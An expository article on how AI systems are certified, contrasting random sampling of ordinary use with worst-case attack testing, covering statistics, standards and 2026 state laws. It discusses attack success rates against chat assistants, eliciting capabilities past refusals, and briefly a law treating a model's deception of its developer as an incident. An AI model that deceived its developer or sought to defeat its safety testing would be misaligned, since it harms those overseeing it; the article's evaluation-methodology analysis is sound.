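# Worst-case and typical-case test conditions in certifying AI systems

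## What an AI certificate claims, and under which conditions

To certify an AI system, a third party, usually a testing laboratory or a standards body, examines the system and issues a certificate stating that it met a specified requirement under specified conditions, with a specified confidence. The laboratory can sample the ordinary use that the system will get, or it can look for the circumstances in which the system does the most harm. This choice of conditions can determine whether the system passes.

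Suppose two companies submit chat assistants, A and B, to the same laboratory. Both assistants are for customers of an online pharmacy. The laboratory counts a failure whenever an assistant gives dangerous output, such as a wrong dose or a recipe for a poison. It counts failures on ordinary requests separately from failures under attack, where an attack is a single deliberate attempt to get dangerous output. All figures in this example are invented.

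| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary requests | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failures under attack | 60% | 20% |

In a million ordinary requests, system A fails 1,000 times and system B fails 5,000 times. In a thousand attacks, A fails 600 times and B fails 200 times. A laboratory that samples ordinary use will prefer A, and one that attacks both systems will prefer B. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, and more of the same testing would only make each more certain.

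Adding up the two columns does not settle the matter either, because the total depends on how common attacks are. A's failure rate is 0.4 percentage points lower on ordinary requests and B's is 40 points lower on attacks, so the two produce equally many failures when the pharmacy gets one attack for every hundred ordinary requests. A fails less often overall only when attacks are rarer than that. This comparison also treats all failures as equally bad, which a certifier might well reject, since a person who has worked to extract a recipe for poison probably means to use it.

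### The four parts of the claim

Written out in full, a certificate for system A might read:

> With 95% confidence, System A, version 2.1, with its output filter on, fails on no more than 0.2% of requests drawn at random from last year's log of customer questions.

The sentence has four parts: a system, a requirement, conditions and a confidence. The system includes everything that shapes the output, so the same model without its filter is a different system and needs its own certificate. The requirement consists of a measured quantity, here the failure rate, and the value the system must meet, called the minimum performance requirement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that general AI standards cannot supply this value, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis.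 The confidence accounts for chance in which cases are drawn for the test. If A's true failure rate on the log were above 0.2%, the laboratory's procedure would issue this certificate at most 5% of the time.

Without its conditions, the certificate would read "System A fails on no more than 0.2% of requests, with 95% confidence." This is true for requests from the log but false for attacks, where the failure rate is 300 times the stated limit. System A fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 60% of attacks, so its failure rate is undefined unless the conditions are specified. Similarly, "water boils at 90 °C" is true on a high mountain but false at the beach. The 95% confidence also applies only to requests drawn from the log, so it does not mean 95% confidence that A is safe.

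A certificate also needs to specify how many attempts an "attack" includes. B fails in 20% of single attempts. If an attacker makes ten attempts, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A certificate that put B's failure rate "under attack" at 20%, without the number of attempts, would mislead anyone whose attackers can keep trying.

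Buyers do not always ask about test conditions. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists four questions for organisations considering AI certification: what is being assessed, against which requirements, by whom, and what people will recognise the certificate for. These are good questions, but a buyer could get satisfactory answers to all four and still not know whether anyone had tested the system by attacking it. Bisconti and Galisai address test conditions more directly, as they want standards to require performance statements "that include uncertainty and conditions of validity", along with a list of the functions tested and the interactions not yet tested.

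### What metrology offers, and where it stops

Makers of measuring instruments have the same problem. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a dictionary of measurement science maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), has separate terms for the different conditions. A laboratory balance can serve as an example, again with invented figures.

The manufacturer tests the balance at 20 °C, in still air, on a level bench, so that buyers can compare the result with those of other balances. JCGM calls such a test condition a *reference operating condition* (entry 4.11), one prescribed for evaluating an instrument's performance or for comparing results. The manufacturer also promises accurate weighing between 10 and 30 °C. That range is a *rated operating condition* (entry 4.9), which JCGM defines as one that must hold during measurement for the instrument to perform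 as designed. The balance can also be left overnight in a van at −20 °C and weigh correctly the next day, back indoors. The cold van is a *limiting operating condition* (entry 4.10), an extreme that the instrument must withstand without damage and without losing accuracy when it returns to its rated conditions. These entry numbers are from the third edition; in the draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the three terms are entries 4.20 to 4.22.

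Much of this carries over to AI certification. A benchmark that every developer runs with the same settings corresponds to a reference operating condition, and the intended purpose in a system's documentation corresponds to the rated range. The term "reference conditions" can mislead, though, because the International Electrotechnical Commission's dictionary uses it in a different sense. Electropedia's *reference conditions* (2001) defines them as the conditions under which an instrument's admissible errors are smallest, so a manufacturer who quotes accuracy under those conditions is quoting the instrument at its best. In AI certification, reference conditions are the inputs, users, tools, safeguards and settings under which the laboratory obtained the certified result. They may be easy or harsh, and a reader has to check which.

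The limiting condition is a poor fit for AI systems. A balance can give wrong readings while being transported, as long as it works correctly afterwards. But an assistant that gives out a recipe for poison during an attack has already done the harm, even if it behaves perfectly afterwards.

The comparison also fails in two more general ways. First, the designer of a balance can list what disturbs it, namely temperature, humidity, vibration, tilt and a few more. JCGM calls these influence quantities, and rated conditions generally fix an interval for each. A chat assistant can be disturbed by any text that a person can type, and nobody has a list of all such text. Second, error in an instrument like a balance tends to change smoothly across an interval, so tests at a handful of temperatures are informative about the temperatures in between. The laboratory can't count on this with a chat assistant.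 Bisconti and Galisai note that small changes in the distribution of the data can cause large drops in performance, and that the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

The other failure matters more. Attackers search for wordings that make an AI system fail, whereas nobody adjusts the temperature of a room to find the point at which a balance errs most. When attackers find a wording that works, they keep it and pass it on. Unlike a rare bad temperature, a rare bad prompt can therefore become common within a day of its discovery, and the low frequency that the laboratory measured is then out of date.

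### Typical-case and worst-case testing

In typical-case testing, the laboratory draws test cases at random from a reference distribution and reports a rate or an average. The reference distribution is a written rule for drawing cases that represent the intended use, such as "a random question from last year's log". In worst-case testing, the laboratory defines a set of conditions and either searches it for the one with the worst result or proves that no condition in the set can push the result past some limit. If f measures how bad the result is, typical-case testing estimates the average of f over a distribution D, and worst-case testing looks for the maximum of f over a set C.

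By this definition, the 60% and 20% in the example are still averages over the attacks the laboratory happened to try. Each is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden result. If the laboratory used several methods of attack equally often, the best one succeeded against B at least 20% of the time, and perhaps far more. A worst-case test is meant to measure the success rate of that best method.

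The set C needs a boundary. Without one, the worst case for any capable model is very bad, because C would include a thief who copies the model and retrains it to cause harm. Certifiers therefore set the boundary with a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, and with what goal, skill, access and budget. One threat model might be "a customer with an ordinary account, no technical training and one evening", and another "a criminal group with programmers and a month". B might deserve a certificate against the customer but not against the group.

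A search can also stop too early. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Finding nothing alarming in four days supports a weaker claim than finding nothing in twenty, so the certificate should list the length of the search among its conditions.

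Typical-case testing is also difficult because the reference distribution is a forecast of how a system will be used, just as the threat model is a forecast of how it will be misused. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of foreseeing either as an open problem in AI assessment, along with the difficulty of building tests that measure what assessors want to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that results reveal much outside the test settings.

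### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The right test conditions depend on what the certifier wants to know about the system. There are at least three possibilities: what the system can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), and what its safeguards stop. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use, such as trained refusal, input or output filtering, or account monitoring.

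Suppose that system B can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses when asked. Even a thousand refusals would not show that B lacks this capability. To measure it, testers have to get past the refusals and bring out the most that the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. If the model still cannot produce a usable recipe, the certifier has a strong result, because there will be no recipe to expose if the filters later fail.

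Propensity calls for nearly the opposite. If the question is whether B volunteers dangerous advice to customers who did not ask for it, testers who push it hard are measuring their own pushing. They should give B ordinary tasks, in its ordinary settings, and watch. (For a tendency that shows itself once in ten million conversations, watching takes too long, and testers have to look for circumstances that bring it on. But they then owe the reader an account of how likely those circumstances are.)

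To test safeguards, the laboratory must leave the filters and refusals on and have attackers of the kind described in the threat model try to get around them. B might have a dangerous capability, no propensity to display it unprompted, and safeguards that stop 80% of single attacks. A buyer who reads "B is safe with respect to chemical weapons" cannot tell which of these the laboratory examined.

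Lawmakers have begun to draw similar distinctions. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities in one clause and mitigations in the next. It counts a model's deception of its own developer as a reportable incident only if the deception happens outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same act by the same model may therefore be an incident under some conditions but not others.

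### Who certifies AI in late 2026

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body, announced three schemes on 14 October 2026. In the one closest to the tests above, BSI examines a finished application built on a large language model, such as a chatbot or a summarising tool, with the customer's own data, prompts and filters in place. Its testers can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent and relevant, and how toxic they are. Biometric Update does not list attack success rate among these measures, and describes the product as an independent evaluation of results. A second scheme does end in a certificate, but it covers how well a developer manages a product's risks. The third, which BSI runs as a pilot, covers biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Until BSI becomes a notified body, one authorised to assess systems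 under the Act, it can help clients prepare for formal certification but cannot grant it. DEKRA, a competitor with Dutch accreditation for the same work, has not announced notified-body status either. TÜV AUSTRIA offers a certificate based on random samples of intended use.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, gives 1 January as the effective date. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the choice of test conditions largely to these organisations, because each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Developers do not have to hire one, and the state does not endorse any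 system. Under an earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models outright, and a certified developer would have had a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injuries. Under the enacted version, an audit is only relevant evidence in such lawsuits.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 large frontier developers must pay for an independent audit every year. These are developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026), and explain each deviation. A framework is a document in which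 the developer sets out its own thresholds and its own way of assessing them. The engrossed text prescribes no test conditions, so it seems that a developer could get a clean report by faithfully carrying out the gentle tests its framework called for.

Congress could still override both state laws. At the end of November 2026 it had passed no statute that does so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, although one of its two sponsors now wants to let stricter state rules stand. The federal government's contribution so far is an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September. The accord includes independent external audits, and CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal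 AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge.

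## Typical-case testing: random samples of intended use

The inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA bases its certificate on random samples of intended use. It has developed this method since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents a first version, which covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning, where a model is trained on examples that include the right answers. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) gives the statistical argument for the method, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme after several years of audits. The core of the certificate is a statistical test, but the auditors also examine software security, ethics and data privacy.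 Outsiders know the scheme mainly from these papers. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the audit catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it.

### From a described use to a verdict

Nessler and colleagues argue that nobody can predict from the training process how well a model will perform. Training sets millions or billions of parameters, and a model that handles three or four inputs correctly may fail on another that lies between them. The laboratory therefore has to measure performance, much as medical researchers measure a drug's effect in randomised studies.

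Typical-case testing starts from a definition of the application domain that is precise enough to draw cases from. Schweighofer and colleagues use the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts made by one type of machine at several sites in Austria. The definition describes the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs (the sizes and colours of the parts, the resolution of the photographs), and the procedure for picking parts at random, which is the reference distribution. Nobody can write such a domain as a formula, so the definition is written in words, which readers may understand differently. Schweighofer and colleagues settle disputes by asking how an average informed user would read the definition, as courts ask about the average consumer in product liability cases.

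Developers often get this step wrong. The auditors found systems that developers had trained and tested only on data from the German-speaking countries but meant to sell across Europe. In other cases, developers had simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting pictures taken under those conditions.

The next step is to set minimum performance requirements. The business case and the law supply initial values, and a risk analysis refines them. Nessler and colleagues explain that in classical engineering, risk managers take the likelihood of a fault as a given. With a trained model, they have to choose the likelihood they can accept, which becomes the target the model must meet. Schweighofer and colleagues tie the strictness of the test to the residual risk the system's developers are willing to bear. This seems to be a weakness, because the people a mistake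 would harm may be willing to bear less.

Finally, the laboratory draws independent cases and tests the system on them. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94 out of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well in 11.7% of such tests. This is above the customary limit of 5%, so luck remains a plausible explanation and the laboratory refuses the certificate. If the system gets 188 out of 200 right, which is also 94%, the figure is 3.2% and the system passes.

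Small tests therefore often fail good systems. With 100 cases, a system must get 96 right to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 94% does so only about 28% of the time. Its developer will be tempted to try again, but repeated attempts also help bad systems pass. A system exactly at the 90% limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing at least one of ten can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a standard remedy for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The laboratory can apply it to repeated attempts only if it knows how many there were.

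### Fresh cases only

Nessler and colleagues reject using one fixed set of test cases for every applicant, even though it would be cheaper, because information about the set will leak into training once a valuable certificate depends on it. This can happen without deliberate cheating, as when an engineer remembers which cases the last version failed and that knowledge influences later design choices. Nessler and colleagues accept fixed benchmarks in research, where the aim is to compare training methods, but a certificate concerns how one particular model will perform in the world.

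They therefore want the laboratory to draw its cases after training has ended. For the pharmacy assistants in the earlier example, "a random question from last year's log" would be a poor rule if the developer had trained the assistant on that log. Questions from the weeks after training would be better. Leaks can also be subtle. Schweighofer and colleagues mention developers who split images from the same video between the training and test data, so that the model was tested on pictures nearly identical to ones it had been trained on. They also describe a bird-call classifier whose recordings of different species come in different file formats, so the model can learn to recognise the formats instead of the calls.

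A third party who wants to check a certificate must then draw new cases by the same rule and should expect a slightly different score. Updates also add work, because any change to the model can make it better or worse, and only a new test can measure the effect. Nessler and colleagues designed their procedure mainly for "locked" systems, which do not change in use, but they allow a small number of controlled updates between tests under certain conditions.

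### Why attacks come second

Nessler and colleagues regard protection against attacks as important but secondary to the model's statistical quality. They keep the two apart because an attacker's inputs usually do not come from the reference distribution, so a random sample from that distribution provides little information about them.

The separation works well for the scratch detector, whose inputs come from a camera above a production line, but less well for a chat assistant. Nessler and colleagues observe that users who dislike an answer will rephrase the question until they get a satisfactory one. Every such user is searching for a particular output, whether or not the purpose is harmful. The researchers conclude that a laboratory can certify how an assistant responds to typical first prompts but can hardly predict what a determined user will get out of it later. By this standard, the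 certificate does not cover even a pharmacy customer's follow-up question.

This ranking therefore reflects what random sampling can measure, and doesn't show that attacks do less harm. The 2025 white paper covers attacks more fully. It lists failure to account for malicious users among developers' typical mistakes, and it allows minimum performance requirements for attacks if someone can express them as measurable quantities. To measure them, the laboratory would have to search for attacks rather than rely on a sample of ordinary use.

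### Red and blue parts

Even without attackers, the same use can be sampled in several defensible ways. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine that 80% of the metal parts are blue and 20% are red. A laboratory could draw parts at random from production or draw equal numbers of each colour. The table shows the overall accuracy of three invented systems under each sampling method.

| Accuracy on red parts | Accuracy on blue parts | Overall, random parts from production | Overall, equal numbers of each colour |
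|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 69% | 45% |
| 85% | 20% | 33% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The system in the top row scores 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 85% = 69% under the first rule and 45%, the plain average of 5% and 85%, under the second. It beats the system in the middle row when the parts are sampled from production, but loses to it when the test uses equal numbers of each kind. Both laboratories tested ordinary parts under ordinary conditions, yet they rank the two systems in opposite order, as happened with the two pharmacy assistants.

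Each sampling rule suits a different purpose. A factory manager who wants to know how many parts the system will misjudge next month should sample from production. But the system could score 80% on that sample while misjudging every red part, as long as it judges every blue part correctly. If the sample contains equal numbers of red and blue parts, the system needs at least 60% accuracy on red parts to score 80%. This protects the minority colour, but the score no longer predicts the factory's results. Schweighofer and colleagues also note that giving red parts half the weight may make little sense if they are very rare.

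The choice matters more when the groups are people, such as customers who write to the pharmacy in their second language. A certificate can avoid much of the problem by stating the accuracy for each group separately. A buyer whose factory makes half its parts in red can then work out that the system in the top row will get 45% of the factory's parts right. The laboratory needs enough cases from each group to measure its accuracy, so testing becomes more expensive as groups are added, and someone still has to decide which groups to include.

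### How many cases the laboratory needs

When failures are rare, the number of cases becomes the main constraint. Suppose that a system fails on each case with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the laboratory cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

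If n randomly sampled cases produce no failures, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A hundred cases without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. A person who takes two minutes to judge each output would need 1,000 hours to judge 30,000.

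The 3/n rule gives the minimum number of requests, and a sensible laboratory will plan for more. In the earlier example, system A failed on 0.1% of ordinary requests, and its certificate set a limit of 0.2%. Under the rule, 1,500 requests without a failure would be enough to support that limit. But A averages 1.5 failures in 1,500 requests, so it would pass only 22% of the time. With 10,000 requests, the laboratory can allow up to 12 failures and still have 95% confidence in the limit, and A would pass about 79% of the time.

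The 3/n rule also applies to miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States. Dividing 3 by 275 million gives the same rate. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, a little under half of RAND's figure. Waymo changed its software during that time, so those miles cannot simply be counted as one test.

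### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one per billion hours. They considered it unreasonable that the requirement formally excluded software faults, but they did not think the number excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

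By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. They calculate that testers would wait on average 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

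Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. For one of them, the trend would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such methods bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. After each repair, the remaining faults are harder to find and each contributes less to the failure rate. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. No reasonable test would find most of these, but a program with thousands of them would fail regularly.

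Cheap computing has eased the problem by letting testers simulate enormous amounts of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the simulation behaves like the real thing and whether the "oracle", the procedure that marks each output as right or wrong, is reliable. The oracle is an obvious worry for chat assistants, because a person or another model has to judge each answer. If the judge misses half of all failures, n cases without a recorded failure support an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n.

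Littlewood and Strigini also object when readers credit them with a fixed limit on what tests can establish, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The lowest failure rate a laboratory can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. When a laboratory cannot show that a system meets a requirement, they see three options: deploying the system with limited confidence, not deploying it, or openly relaxing the requirement. They consider relaxing the requirement a political decision about acceptable risk, which certifiers should not avoid by overstating the technical evidence.

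### Letting an authority set the limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build a certification procedure around that political decision. In the first stage, a public authority sets the failure probability society will tolerate and the set of input variations the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare the tolerated probability to a speed limit, which lawmakers set knowing that some people will die at legal speeds. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme leaves the equivalent decision largely to the developer.

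In the second stage, the developer runs two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies, each within the permitted variations. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy, then estimates the probability that this confidence will cross the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error to get an upper limit. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the tolerated probability.

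RoMA can report very small probabilities from modest samples because it assumes that the recorded confidences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If their average lies six standard deviations below the failure threshold, the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even if only a thousand copies were tested and none came close to failing. A statistical test checks whether the thousand values fit the curve. But hardly any of them will lie more than about three standard deviations from the average, so the test provides very little evidence about the fit at six. If extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, the true failure probability could be thousands of times higher.

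Levy and Perl cite two comparisons of RoMA's estimates with exact results. On small networks of about 300 neurons from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. When researchers altered single characters in the input to language models, the confidences often failed the test for normality, yet the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is good accuracy when about 6% of the altered inputs cause a failure, as they did here, but the error is 17 times as large as a tolerated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

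When the confidences do not fit the curve, Levy and Perl say the developer can either check every possible variation, which quickly becomes impractical, or narrow the set of variations until the fit is good and state clearly what the certificate leaves out. For language models, they suggest replacing random typing errors with substitutions of words close in meaning. This may improve the fit, but the certificate would then not cover the typing errors that the pharmacy's customers will still make.

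A small margin of error also requires a very large sample. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, to calculate in advance how many samples are needed to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. They do not give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take over 70,000 years at a million samples per second. A test that simply counts failures would need 4.6 billion samples if it found none. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and call for research into more efficient methods.

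Their case study of an automatic emergency brake illustrates the procedure but does not test a real product. It sets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, whereas the tools measure the probability of failure per altered image. If the camera delivered ten images a second, each with an independent chance of failure, meeting the target would require a failure probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. gRoMA starts only from photographs that the network classifies correctly, so its measurements exclude pedestrians whom the brake misses in clear images.

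RoMA follows aviation practice in treating failures as natural, random events, so Levy and Perl's certificate does not cover malicious attacks. They warn that random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where the system fails catastrophically, in which case the procedure would certify an unsafe system. The most useful part of the proposal is probably the first stage, which would require someone accountable to the public to write down a number before the test. That stage would work just as well with a plain count of failures.

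### Looking harder at critical cases

A common objection to typical-case testing is that an average can hide rare failures that do great harm. Nessler and colleagues allow the laboratory to draw more cases from critical regions, provided it can mathematically justify how it corrects the result for the oversampling.

Suppose that one in a thousand questions to the pharmacy assistant is about a dose for a small child. A random sample of 10,000 questions will contain only about ten of these. The laboratory instead draws 5,000 questions about small children and 5,000 others. It finds 50 failures among the questions about children, a rate of 1%, and none among the others. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, it gives each group its true share:

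0.001 × 1% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.001%

An ordinary sample of 10,000 questions would have missed this problem about 90% of the time, but the extra cases revealed it. Correcting for the oversampling brings the estimated rate back down to one failure in 100,000 questions, so the assistant would pass almost any requirement for its overall failure rate. The verdict changes only if the requirements give wrong doses for children extra weight or a separate limit. Schweighofer and colleagues provide for separate requirements for parts of the domain.

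Because the method leaves only 5,000 cases for other questions, the laboratory can show only that their failure rate is below 0.06%, rather than below 0.03% as it could with all 10,000. This is worthwhile only if the testers have guessed correctly where the dangerous failures are. They also need to know how common the critical cases are in real use. Levy and Perl face the same difficulty with their emergency brake. They multiply the probability of failure in glare, or with a scratched lens, by an estimate of how often that condition occurs. If glare is ten times as common as they estimated, it contributes ten times as many failures as they calculated.

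### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each test case. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question it refuses once may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the probability of a dangerous answer to a given query its elicitation probability. Measuring it lets testers see how likely a dangerous answer was even when the model refused, whereas an ordinary test records only the refusal.

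Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. The logarithm of Q(n) follows a power law in n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries gets a dangerous answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 would probably have shown only refusals. To make such forecasts, Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger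 numbers of queries.

To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, though, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In a more realistic test, which used repeated samples of a model's actual answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

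For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the (suitably transformed) values instead of a line to the ten highest. The bell curve underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, while their own method did so 34% of the time. When they forecast how often queries would pass a danger level that no test query had reached, their method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 and the bell curve by a factor of at least 2,000. These results come from a different problem than RoMA's, but they show how badly a curve fitted mostly to ordinary cases can misjudge extreme ones.

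The work also shows how small risks accumulate. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%, even though no single query looks worrying. A laboratory that set a limit only for the most dangerous query would overlook this accumulated risk.

A certifier could use such forecasts to decide where to test more, but they can't yet support a certificate on their own. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement, so their forecasts lack the stated confidence that a certificate needs. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular assistants answer billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment from the same source, and left to later work how real attackers change their queries when the model refuses.

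## Worst-case testing: proofs and attacks over a bounded set of inputs

Jones and colleagues try to forecast the worst query that will turn up in a large deployment. Worst-case testing is about the worst query that anyone could choose from a stated set, however unlikely it is to turn up by chance. For a classifier, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the worst-case loss as

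average over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The tester may replace x with any altered version x′ within a distance ε of it, as measured by D. The loss L measures how bad the classifier's output f(x′) is. For each photograph, the tester finds the allowed version with the highest loss, then averages these losses over all the photographs. The laboratory therefore still needs a reference distribution to draw the photographs from.

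For a chat assistant, the loss can be the probability that a message gets a dangerous answer, and the set C can be any collection of messages. Enlarging C can never lower the maximum loss, because the larger set still contains the old worst message. A developer can therefore get a better worst-case result by shrinking C instead of improving the system. Nearly every assistant will pass if C contains only a hundred polite questions about opening hours. The claim that a system "passed worst-case testing" is uninformative unless the certificate specifies C.

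Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make a similar complaint about the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify what they must withstand. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of deliberate attack on its images. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Both studies tested robustness, but a detector that does well on American X-rays may still fail on images that someone has tampered with.

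### Bounds from above and below

Laboratories cannot find the maximum by trying every message, since a keyboard with 95 characters allows about 10³⁹⁵⁵ different messages of 2,000 characters. They instead look for upper bounds, which the maximum cannot exceed, or lower bounds, which it cannot fall below.

A proof that no message in C has more than a 5% chance of getting a dangerous answer would give an upper bound of 5% on the maximum chance. A successful attack gives a lower bound. If testers find a message in C that gets a dangerous answer 30% of the time, the maximum is at least 30%, whatever they find later.

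A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound. If testers draw 10,000 of these messages at random and none fails, they can infer from the 3/n rule that at most about 0.03% of the set fails. But 0.03% of 10³⁹⁵⁵ is more than 10³⁹⁵¹ messages, and an attacker needs to find only one that fails.

Random tests are unlikely to catch a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, but Carlini and colleagues point out that someone deliberately looking for it may find it. They also argue that if a powerful adversary tries hard to make a system misbehave and cannot, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't do so either. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence that the system will withstand future attackers, who may know more than the testers did.

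A laboratory that has searched for successful attacks, but has not proved that none exist, should certify only the search. The certificate should state how long the search lasted, who the testers were, what access they had and what they failed to find.

### Randomised smoothing

Proofs about neural networks are hard to obtain when the networks are large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful alteration exists within the distance limit. A conservative method either certifies the input or gives no result, and it sometimes gives no result when no harmful alteration exists. At the time, nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Conservative methods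 worked on somewhat larger networks, but not on any that could classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

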